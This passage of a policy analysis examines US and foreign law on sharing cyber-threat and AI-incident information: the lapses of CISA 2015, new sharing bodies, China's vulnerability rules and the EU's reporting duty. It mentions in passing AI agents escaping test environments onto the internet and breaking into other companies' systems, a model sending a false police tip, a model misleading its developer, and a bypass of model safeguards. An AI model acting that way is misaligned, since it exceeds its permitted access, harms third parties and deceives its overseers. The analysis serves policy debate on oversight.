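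Mondaq's *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion* lists two further protections, for attorney-client privilege and for proprietary information that companies give to the government. Without the first, a company that passed on its lawyers' findings about a break-in might lose the right to keep those findings out of court. The act preserves the privilege only for information shared with the federal government, so a developer that sends the same findings to a competitor has to rely on a contract.

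Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The contractor's name in the stolen-login example could probably stay, because the thief was using it. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector-general reviews have found no personal data shared in violation of the act.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also make some sharing under the act compulsory, for instance by requiring cloud providers and cybersecurity firms to share threat information, since they collect it from many customers. It presents this as an option but does not recommend it.

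### Whether a misbehaving model counts as a cyber threat

The act does not mention AI, and according to CNAS, neither does the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on it, updated in November 2025. A developer's lawyers therefore have to work from the general definition of a cybersecurity threat, which is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the security of a system or the information on it. The definition doesn't require the attacker to be human. The table applies it to events of the kind seen in 2026, though a court could interpret some of them differently.

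| What the developer wants to share | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How its agents broke into another company | Almost certainly | It describes the exploitation of flaws and the harm that followed |
| How its agents got out of a test and onto the internet | Probably | They defeated a security control, although the control and the agents belonged to the same company |
| Why its staff let the test continue after an alert | Probably not | It describes the company's decision, not the threat |
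| A false tip that its model sent through a police website | Doubtful | The model used a public form, as any visitor could |
| A model that misleads its developer without getting past any security control | Probably not | Nobody's system or data is at risk yet |
| A rival that copies a model by querying it at scale | Unclear | The act excludes actions that only break a consumer's terms of service |

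The act thus protects a company well when it shares technical traces, but poorly when it explains why it failed to act on them. In OpenAI's case, other developers would have learned a lot from hearing that on-call staff had judged June's alert unimportant, but that detail would also be the most useful one to a plaintiff's lawyer.

The last row concerns distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Distillation has many legitimate uses, but developers complain that foreign competitors do it on an industrial scale and against their terms of service. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of signs of distillation, including unusual patterns of queries and coordinated groups of accounts. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS piece and runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security companies, told Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing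 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he could make a good argument that the existing text covers much of what is needed for AI, but that it would "absolutely" benefit from definitions that cover distillation.

Distillation also provides the clearest evidence that legal fear stops AI companies from talking to each other. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that the forum had been cautious about antitrust law even when discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The caution is understandable, since an obvious countermeasure is for competitors to compare suspicious customers and refuse to serve them, which looks a lot like exchanging customer lists and organising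 a boycott.

CISA 2015 was in force when Meserole testified, so renewing it unchanged would not solve this problem. Developers would need a wider exemption or clear guidance from the antitrust authorities, and Meserole asked for such guidance. But distillation is unusual because the developers would be protecting their own business as well as the public. Their reluctance to discuss it is therefore weaker evidence of whether they would share their own mistakes if the law allowed it.

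### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress set CISA 2015 to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Companies had no protection from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the renewal President Trump signed on 3 February applied retroactively from the original expiry. Companies that had shared information during the gaps were therefore protected, but they could not have known this when they decided whether to share.

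That renewal ran to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

MeriTalk reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep Section 1706 of the House's annual defence policy bill in the final version. The section would extend the act through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain the ability to share indicators in real time. The signatories include the US Chamber of Commerce and groups from banking, energy, health care and water, which suggests that demand for protection goes well beyond technology companies.

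The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The Senate's version stalled on 14 July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 because of disputes unrelated to cybersecurity, over Iran and military spending. Separate bills to renew the act for ten years have support from both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech.

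By 23 November, Congress had not agreed on a renewal, with 18 days left before the protections expired. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the defence bill's future as uncertain, with Democrats about to take over both chambers. Another short extension would keep the protections in force but leave companies facing a new expiry date.

The lapses should show how much the protections matter. Before the first one, a congressional staff member predicted that threat-information sharing might fall by "80 to 90 percent". CNAS quoted this estimate in March 2026 and expected a sharp decline if the law expired. Yet Daniel told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the law had no long-term renewal.

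The two statements don't quite contradict each other. Daniel was talking about a year when the act was in force most of the time, and companies may have kept sharing during the gaps because they expected Congress to restore it. Six weeks is also a short time to end contracts and change habits. Still, nobody has produced figures showing a fall close to 80 percent, and the staff member's number looks more like a warning to Congress than a measurement.

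The total amount shared could stay stable even if the most useful material was lost. During the first lapse, the law firm Goodwin's *CISA 2015 Lapses with Reauthorization Uncertain* (2025) advised companies to reconsider how much risk they would accept in sharing sensitive indicators, "especially early-stage or borderline signals". If clients followed that advice, a sharing group would still have received thousands of known bad addresses but fewer uncertain warnings. Daniel also thought the act's uncertain status had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share. This matters for AI because many of the companies that ought to be sharing are new.

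The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, heard similar worries. Bureaucracy Times reports that the experts in GAO's 20 November study described uncertainty about liability as a key reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. GAO included long-term liability protection among 16 policy options. This is evidence of what experts believe, and a company embarrassed by an incident has an obvious reason to blame the law for its silence.

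The events of summer 2026 are a harder test for voluntary sharing. CISA 2015 was in force from February, so its protections were available when OpenAI had its early warnings in May and June. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI warned nobody else about the escapes. Supporters can reply that the law's coverage of misbehaving models was unclear, but clearer coverage would not have helped if OpenAI's staff didn't recognise the warnings.

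### The bodies built for AI

Legal protection is of little use without someone to share with. Several bodies now exist or are planned, and they do rather different jobs.

| Body | Main purpose | What it had produced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential sharing among six large developers | A working mechanism, with results that outsiders cannot see |
| AI-ISAC | Threat intelligence about AI across all sectors | A draft memo by February 2026 |
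| Gold Eagle | Sorting and fixing software flaws that AI finds | A government clearinghouse |
| ANCHOR-CI | Meetings between agencies and infrastructure companies | Still in development in February 2026 |
| SAFE | Confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses | Draft principles in August 2026 |

The Frontier Model Forum most closely resembles the club in the worked example. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and all of them have signed an agreement to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. Meserole told the subcommittee that leading developers also have their own agreements with government agencies.

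He testified about nine days after OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet. There is no sign that he or any other member knew. Anthropic, which belongs to the same forum, searched its records only after OpenAI's public statement in July. Either no warning had passed through the forum or the warning had not persuaded Anthropic to look. Hugging Face, the eventual victim, is not a member, so it would not have received a warning even if the forum had worked perfectly.

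Members also publish some information. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat-intelligence group, told the same hearing that Google publishes a quarterly report on how attackers abuse AI. Her group had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw. No law compelled Google to publish this useful information, but it concerns other people's crimes and advertises Google's skill at detecting them. A report on Google's own failures would be a better test of voluntary sharing.

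The Trump administration promised an AI-ISAC in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and would help AI companies share threat information and brief the government. Six months later, CISA's Nick Andersen said it was still a "pre-decisional memo" and told Nextgov and other reporters that he knew of no launch date. The delay was partly deliberate, since officials did not want to duplicate private groups or push the industry into forming a rival group.

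The Information Technology ISAC thinks the government should not build a new ISAC for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is just one of the tools that attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. Existing centres already discuss AI threats, know what their own sectors need, and have trusted ways to exchange sensitive material with the government. Officials who have intelligence about AI threats can already share it.

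IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention. But it is right that trust takes years to build and that a new centre would start without it. Its comparison works for criminals who use AI to write phishing emails, but less well for the theft of model weights or for an agent that leaves its test environment with no criminal involved. A bank's security team has little experience of either. A special group for AI developers inside an existing ISAC might solve most of this without a new institution.

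ANCHOR-CI is meant to replace the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, the 2006 framework for meetings between government and infrastructure companies. Andersen said in February that the old framework did not explicitly focus on cybersecurity. The new one would let CISA set up working groups on specific topics and include companies that had no clear place before. AI developers are good candidates because they have no sector of their own. These meetings help participants get to know each other, but they are not a system for sending urgent warnings.

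Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws, has a narrower job. The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department run it under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. According to Mondaq, Gold Eagle passes reports it has checked to software makers through a Carnegie Mellon University platform, and does not replace the older system for disclosing flaws. CISA 2015 probably protects much of what companies send to Gold Eagle, because the act's definition of an indicator includes security flaws. But Mondaq advises companies to check the terms of participation and look for other protections in case the act expires.

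The main bottleneck may be fixing flaws rather than sharing them. Jack Cable, who runs a software-security company, told the June hearing that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 flaws found with its Mythos model, and that only 6 percent, or about 90, had been fixed. A clearinghouse that doubled the number of reports without helping anyone repair the software would lengthen the backlog. Removing duplicates and ranking the rest by danger, which Gold Eagle is supposed to do, would help more.

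The most relevant proposal for the incidents of 2026 is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance announced on 4 August. More than 120 technology organisations belong to the alliance, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The draft calls for confidential reports of incidents and near misses, prompt notice to anyone affected, and joint analysis aimed at learning instead of blame. Independent governors would keep any single company from controlling the findings. SAFE could then publish tests and detection rules for other organisations to use.

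Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs explained to Infosecurity Magazine why the ordinary system for software flaws is inadequate. When a model finds and uses access it should not have had, there may be no flaw to number and no patch to issue. The model may also behave differently the next time. Other developers need to know what the model was trying to do, what it could reach and which safeguard failed. SAFE's draft covers all of these details, but CISA 2015's protection is least certain for them. Since the scheme is voluntary, it will be of little use to other developers unless the companies that train the most capable models join and contribute.

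All of these bodies mainly collect what companies know. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre where information would also flow from government to developers, and both would combine what they know about how hostile groups seek and use dangerous AI capabilities. Much of the government's knowledge is highly classified, so a developer may be designing safeguards against attackers whom an intelligence agency understands much better. Hersman thinks the need is greatest for biological weapons. Cyberattacks are common and companies have ways to share information about them, but no established channel exists for biological threats.

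Hersman's proposal followed a month that had strained trust between the government and AI developers. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5, over a method of bypassing their safeguards that Anthropic considered narrow. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with officials. Hersman describes the two sides as improvising the rules without a shared set of facts, which a fusion centre might have supplied. But after June, developers may also worry that a candid remark at the centre could lead to another withdrawal, and protection from lawsuits does not address that fear.

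House Republicans have proposed applying the same principle after an incident. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes the ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in November 2026, which would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could not regulate anyone, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings, so companies would have less to fear from telling it the truth. However, a majority of the board would have to vote for each investigation.

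### How companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023, the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI developers, including one to share information about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept these commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, four of them about sharing: whether the company shared information with other companies, whether it shared information with governments, whether it took part in a forum for sharing, and whether that forum shared information on risks.

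The average score across all 30 questions was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, and each scored at least 60 percent. This gives some support to the case for voluntary sharing, but it doesn't show that joining the forum made companies behave better. Members are large developers that already had safety staff and a habit of publishing, and membership would count towards at least one of the sharing questions.

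The method is also least reliable for the sharing commitment, because confidential sharing is supposed to leave no public trace. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and they acknowledge that a company might keep a commitment without saying so. A company that privately warned its rivals every week could score zero, while one that joined a forum and never shared anything useful could score well. The stronger criticism is that the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report after six months on what they have done for each one. For sharing, even a count of warnings sent and received would be an improvement and could be published without revealing secrets.

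Written promises also tend to give companies a lot of discretion. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the safety policies that 12 AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. In many of the policies, companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, or would take it "as appropriate". Some commitments had become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

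These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry will compare badly with aviation. But a company that adopted the best existing practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. A sharing agreement should avoid words like "appropriate" and use commitments that somebody can check, such as a promise to warn other members within three days when an agent reaches an outside system.

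In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what the AI security field should do. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The lower ranking for cost-effectiveness makes sense, because a trusted exchange needs staff and legal agreements and takes years to build, while the top-ranked project was a public library of security tools and advice.

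The sample is small and not random. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the company that built the test environments behind Anthropic's four break-ins, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring it business. They do not single out sharing as one of these conflicts, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The ranking also doesn't settle whether sharing should be compulsory, because participants ranked "dedicated, trusted systems" for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and lessons, which could describe either a voluntary club or a legal duty with good confidentiality rules.

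## The case against sending more information to governments

Compulsory reporting and protected voluntary sharing would both give governments more information about AI companies' weaknesses. Opponents think this is a mistake in either case. They fear that the information will be stolen, that officials will use it against the companies that sent it or their customers, and that the process will slow down defenders who could have managed without it.

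### China's 48-hour rule

China shows what a government can do with such information. In July 2021 three Chinese agencies published rules on software vulnerabilities that took effect that September. A company doing business in China must report a flaw in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it. Researchers may not publish details before a fix exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that researchers also may not share details with any overseas organisation except the product's maker, and it found no sign that the rules changed around April 2026. The ministry therefore usually learns of a flaw while attackers can still use it.

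A report meant to help others defend against a flaw can reach professional attackers in three steps. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the industry ministry must pass companies' reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national response centre, which runs its own database and shares it with technical partners. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that hacks foreign targets, and a security company that has worked for the Chinese military.

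This shows that the intelligence service has access, but not that it has used any particular flaw. The evidence of use is less direct. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more previously unknown flaws in the year after the rules began and thought the rules were a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, states more bluntly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

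The older evidence is better, and it comes from a voluntary scheme. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed publication dates in the Ministry of State Security's own database of software flaws. It concluded that the ministry had probably delayed publishing the most serious flaws so that its hackers could use them first. A government can therefore be tempted to misuse a store of flaws even when reporting is voluntary, although compulsory reporting makes the store bigger.

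Public warnings may also have suffered. CNCERT/CC's database used to publish a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, but in 2022 it published ten. Although the centre may have been waiting for fixes, as the new rules require, Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the manufacturers were not receiving the reports. One foreign manufacturer told them that it was reporting flaws in its own products to the ministry and getting nothing back. Of the 2,099 flaws in Chinese companies' products that were published in the year to September 2026, 94 percent had an international CVE number, so published flaws do reach the rest of the world. But the figure doesn't measure how long the ministry had them first or how many it never released.

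Democracies have rules on when governments may keep software flaws secret, but those rules can still leave a company that reports a flaw relying on officials' judgement. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh the public's safety against the intelligence value of keeping a flaw secret. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes that process as generally favouring disclosure, but officials can still keep some flaws secret.

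Cary and Del Rosso oppose copying the Chinese system, but they identify a possible benefit. If security companies could read every report in China's database of reported flaws, they could write rules to detect attacks before a fix existed. That would be a significant advantage over the American system, in which a security company mostly learns of a flaw from a public listing or from an attack on its own customers. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that Chinese companies have this access.

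### How dangerous a store would be

Cary and Del Rosso argue that a US store of reported flaws would do little for defence, because the government cannot defend private networks and companies already fix flaws quickly. They cite an average of nine days from report to fix in 2018 and 2019. But quick fixes also make a stolen list less useful, so this argument weakens both the case for the store and the concern about its theft.

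The number of unfixed flaws in a store is roughly the number that arrive each day multiplied by the days each one takes to fix. If ten arrive a day and companies take nine days to fix each one, a thief who copies the store gets about 90 working flaws. If AI models raise reports to 100 a day and overworked maintainers take 90 days to fix each one, the thief gets about 9,000. These numbers are invented, but both changes are plausible, since Anthropic's Mythos model has already found flaws much faster than companies can fix them. Flaws also remain dangerous after a fix is published, until users apply it. In a survey by the EU agency ENISA, 45 percent of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical fixes to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

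Some AI weaknesses may never be fixed. If a developer reports a way around the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded, it can release a safer version but cannot recall the old one. An attacker who obtained the report could use it for as long as anyone ran the old model.

### Europe's narrower rule

The European Union tried to get the benefit of early reports while storing less information. Article 14 of its Cyber Resilience Act has applied since 11 September 2026 to companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU. It generally doesn't cover cloud services that aren't part of a product, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It would therefore probably cover an AI coding tool that people install, but not a chatbot they use through a website.

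| | China's 2021 rule | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any flaw the company discovers | A flaw that a malicious actor is exploiting, or a severe incident |
| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and, normally, ENISA |
| Onward sharing | Police ministry; CNCERT/CC and its partners | Response teams in other EU countries where the product is available |
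| Publication | After a fix, or earlier if the product's owner and the ministry agree | After a fix, if the manufacturer agrees |

The most important difference is what triggers a report. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* notes that a flaw does not have to be reported merely because it was unknown, if there is no evidence of malicious use. Every exploited flaw in the European store is already known to at least one attacker. Someone who stole the list could still spread that knowledge from one criminal group to many, but would gain far less than from a list of flaws that no attacker had found.

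In October 2023, 56 experts from organisations including Google, Trend Micro and Citizen Lab signed an open letter objecting to the draft law's vulnerability disclosure requirements, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that also signed. R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), which contains the text, warns that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unfixed flaws without being able to do much about them. It adds that governments might use the flaws for surveillance, that outsiders might steal them, and that a skilled person who knew a flaw existed could often find it even without technical details. That last risk is greater now that AI models find flaws so quickly. The signatories also feared that manufacturers would become less willing to hear from researchers if each report set off a round of government notices.

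Critics of the EU's reporting duty got some of what they asked for. They wanted the law to exclude flaws that only good-faith researchers had exploited, and the final definition does so by requiring a malicious actor. They also wanted companies to report only after a fix was public, but the EU refused. Their first request was an explicit ban on using reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack. The summary of the duty in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* mentions no such ban.

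The main safeguard limits who else sees a report. In exceptional circumstances, a national response team may delay passing one to other countries' teams if it has good security reasons. In the rarest cases, ENISA gets only part of the information, according to Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. The early warning is also brief. For an exploited flaw, it must at least name the EU countries where the company knows the product is available. That would not help a thief much, but the 72-hour notification contains more.

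There is little experience with the system so far. Dan Jones, an adviser at the security company Tanium, writes that the deadline "passed quietly". A quiet start might mean that the system works, that companies have had little to report, or that many don't yet know they are covered. There are no publicly known thefts of reports from the platform.

The definition could be hard to apply to AI incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in JFrog's software. If Article 14 had applied then, and JFrog sold that software in the EU, it would have had to decide within about a day whether an AI agent in a company's own test was a "malicious actor", even though JFrog's customers needed protection either way.

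### The break-in at CISA

Opponents can point out that CISA, the agency that would receive American reports, has already been breached. In January 2024, an intruder got into two of its systems, Cybersecurity Dive reported. One was CISA Gateway, a collection of tools and vulnerability assessments for critical infrastructure. The other, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, held chemical plants' security plans and their assessments of their own weak points, along with personal data on 506,191 people whom the government had checked for links to terrorism.

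The intruder used flaws in Ivanti remote-access equipment. CISA had issued an emergency directive about those flaws to other federal agencies on 19 January, four days before the break-in began, and said it had promptly followed the directive itself. CISA learned of the break-in from a security researcher and one of its own suppliers, according to a reply from its director. Grassley (2025), then chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, attached the reply to a letter demanding more answers.

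It isn't known whether the intruder took anything. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence of theft and says that the data was encrypted. But the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that CISA could not rule out access or theft with high confidence because of the "limited visibility" inside an antiquated system. The department had found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, though it thought the intruder could not have seen them. CISA had no addresses for the people in the database, so it asked the chemical companies to warn them.

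Supporters of reporting can fairly answer that companies get hacked too, and that chemical plants would be at greater risk if nobody had ever checked their plans, but neither point justifies keeping so much data for so long. The personal records went back to December 2015, and the vetting had ended in July 2023, six months before the break-in. If CISA had deleted each record when it was no longer needed, the intruder would have had far less to find. Deleting records this way would also help protect AI incident reports, though it would do less for security plans, which stay sensitive for as long as a company follows them.

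### Whether officials punished candour in 2026

A company that tells officials about a weakness gives them a reason to act against the company. In June 2026, in the case AI developers probably remember best, the government made Anthropic withdraw two models over a weakness in their safeguards. It used export controls, which had no settled procedure for such a case. Hersman calls the government's approach "seemingly punitive and arbitrary". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

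This is good evidence that officials may react quickly and harshly to news of a weakness, but not that they punish companies for reporting one, because the public accounts do not show that Anthropic itself reported the weakness. A developer's lawyer might not care about this distinction, since a report would give officials the same kind of news.

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened another inquiry, this one into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. That month a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the whole industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that the commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the disclosure can't have caused that inquiry, although it may have given investigators more to ask about.

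Hawley's inquiry followed OpenAI's disclosure, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and found the name of an OpenAI server in its own records. If OpenAI had not come forward, Hugging Face would probably have named it, and a senator would have been at least as interested. Governments also investigate when they are the victims. In September, according to Jones's *Cyber resilience reporting*, Australia's prime minister said that an AI agent had got into a government health portal. Officials in that position will want answers from a developer whether or not it has come forward.

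Anthropic's break-ins are a better test, because the company might have been able to keep them secret. After it disclosed them, a congressman sent it two rounds of questions. After it disclosed the false police tip and the visa forms, the White House demanded immediate reporting from the whole industry. These responses were unwelcome, but no public record shows that any agency fined Anthropic for what it disclosed. One company over a few months is a small sample, and the Federal Trade Commission has not finished. The administration seems to take the fear seriously, since it asked agencies in November to limit companies' liability.

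A reporting law can lead to punishment for a useful disclosure. In 2021 a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used logging component, and the company told the volunteers who maintain it and could fix the flaw. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* recounts press reports that the Chinese government then sanctioned Alibaba for breaking its reporting rule. A company that saw this would be more careful to tell the government first.

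### Privacy and free speech

When Congress debated CISA 2015, EFF and other civil-liberties groups opposed it as a surveillance law. They argued that its definition of a threat was vague and that companies protected from lawsuits would hand over customers' data too readily. They also objected that the government could use the data for more than security, and the act does let the government use shared indicators to investigate some other crimes, including identity theft and espionage.

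The act's clean record in inspector-general reviews is the best reply to the groups' objection, but only a partial one. The groups objected to what the act allows, and a company can send the government an innocent person's address while fully complying with it.

Sharing data from AI companies poses a greater privacy risk, because people tell chatbots things that an ordinary security log would never contain. An indicator of a hacking attempt used to be an address or a file, but for a model developer it may be a conversation. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are trying to misuse its model, and its detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent user in a thousand. It would flag 900 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. If the developer sent the flagged conversations to the government, more than 99 percent of the users affected would be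 innocent. Staff could check the conversations first, but they would still have to read innocent people's conversations to do so.

The privacy objection is much stronger against a duty to share intelligence on suspected misuse than against a duty to report a company's own failures. For example, a developer can explain how its agents left a test environment without naming any customers, because none were involved.

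Senator Rand Paul objects on free-speech grounds. In return for a long renewal of CISA 2015, he wants an amendment that, as he describes it to Roll Call, would make it illegal for the government to restrict speech by sending the FBI to threaten social media companies. He is angry that CISA, the agency, tried to influence what platforms allowed people to post about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the agency with the act, which has the same initials.

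Peters seems right about the act, which covers technical indicators and doesn't give anyone power over posts. Congress could ban such pressure in a separate law and renew the act as it stands. But Paul's worry is relevant to AI. An official who receives a developer's confidential reports could also have views on what the developer's models should say about an election. If the official used the same private channel to ask for changes to the models' answers, outsiders couldn't tell security advice from political pressure.

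### Clearinghouses and the alternative

The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, argues that government clearinghouses don't work well. Its main evidence is Automated Indicator Sharing, the government's system for exchanging indicators between computers under CISA 2015. The number of participants fell 65 percent from its peak in 2020, and by 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants were left. One private platform supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection. Recipients often ignored the indicators because they came without the context needed to act on them safely.

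The group therefore objected to the AI clearinghouse that the White House ordered in June 2026 and later named Gold Eagle. It objected more strongly to a provision of the same order that lets developers give the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Officials would then help choose which "trusted partners" get early access. Participation is officially voluntary, but the group expects strong pressure to take part. It fears that the arrangement would delay defenders, allow political influence over releases, and favor companies close to the government.

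An alternative to sending governments more information is to give defenders the tools directly. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected companies use Mythos to search their own code before the public had access to it. The Internet Governance Project says these companies found thousands of flaws and fixed them before attackers could use them. No report had to pass through an agency, and the people who found the flaws were the ones who understood the software.

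This is a good way to find flaws in software, but it does not solve the problem that came up in 2026. A company that searches its own code with Mythos still doesn't learn that another developer's agents are escaping from their tests. Glasswing also hasn't cleared the backlog of unfixed flaws. The favouritism remains too, because Anthropic, rather than the government, chose the partners. The Internet Governance Project itself accepts that Glasswing's "club governance structure" needs to change.

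The evidence from Automated Indicator Sharing is also narrower than the conclusion, because the system carried large numbers of addresses and similar traces, not detailed accounts of serious incidents. But recipients need staff to turn either into a warning. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that CISA had been issuing fewer alerts, which he put down to cuts in money and staff. Sending more reports to such an agency might only add to its backlog.

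### Small developers and open weights

A reporting duty has fixed costs. Somebody has to know the rules, decide whether an event qualifies and write the notice, and this takes about as long at a small company as at a large one. If it costs $200,000 a year, that is 0.001 percent of revenue for a developer that brings in $20 billion, but 10 percent for a start-up that brings in $2 million. Jones adds that at many suppliers the engineers who write the notice are the ones who should be fixing the flaw.

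Lawmakers can limit this burden by exempting small companies, and the main American proposals for AI mostly do so by covering only frontier developers. However, they may then miss a serious incident at a small company. Europe has made a similar allowance for open-source software. Organisations that support open-source projects must report only as far as they take part in development, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), and Markovic says this duty starts in December 2027.

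Open-weight developers have a different problem because they can't see what people do with downloaded models. They could easily comply with a duty to report what they know, but they would have little to report. They couldn't comply with a duty to monitor how people use their models without ending open release. A law that imposed this monitoring duty on every developer would therefore favor companies that sell access through their own servers, even if that wasn't its purpose. A fair law would require open-weight developers to report only events they can observe, such as a break-in at their own offices or a dangerous result in their own tests.

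Sharing can also help small companies. Cary and Del Rosso point out that large security firms see more attacks because they have more customers, and that a common database would erode this advantage. They consider this a drawback because it would disrupt the market, but a small AI developer with access to the database would probably welcome it. If only a few trusted partners had access, the large companies would keep their advantage and gain the government's information as well.

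### What rivals might learn from each other

Competition law normally discourages rivals from meeting privately to exchange information. Regular meetings about security could lead to conversations about prices, customers or release dates, even if nobody planned it. The Internet Governance Project calls the legal obstacles "a myth", because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have said for more than two decades that properly designed sharing of technical threat data does not break antitrust law. But an agency's policy statement doesn't bind a private company that sues. CISA 2015 also exempts such sharing from antitrust law, yet neither the statement nor the exemption was enough to get the Frontier Model Forum to discuss countermeasures against distillation.

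Security information is harder to separate from business information in AI than in banking. A bank can give competitors an attacker's address without revealing anything about its own prices. But if a developer warns its rivals that an unreleased model escaped from a test, it also reveals that the model exists, roughly what it can do and perhaps that its release will be late. If the rivals then agreed to delay their own models until they had all fixed the problem, they might make everyone safer, but they would also be agreeing to restrict supply, as cartels do.

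Reporting to a government agency largely avoids the risk of collusion, because the agency can remove the commercial details before it warns anyone else. But it creates the central store of information that worries the security experts. Companies could avoid creating that store by sharing directly with each other, but that would bring back the risk of collusion. Critics who raise both objections have to say which risk they would rather accept, or explain why developers should go without one another's warnings.

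## What finance and energy show about compulsion

American banks and power companies have exchanged warnings about attackers since the late 1990s, and the law also requires both to report incidents. Supporters of voluntary sharing credit the trust that developed between security teams, while supporters of compulsion reply that regulators were watching both sectors the whole time. Each explanation fits a different kind of information. Companies have mostly shared warnings about attackers by choice, but much of what regulators know about companies' own failures comes from mandatory reports.

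### How the banks came to share

The presidential directive of May 1998, which led to the first ISACs, did not require companies to join and left the design to industry. Financial companies set up theirs, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), in 1999. Members pay dues that rise with the size of the firm. They can sign their reports or send them anonymously, which helps when the information might embarrass the firm.

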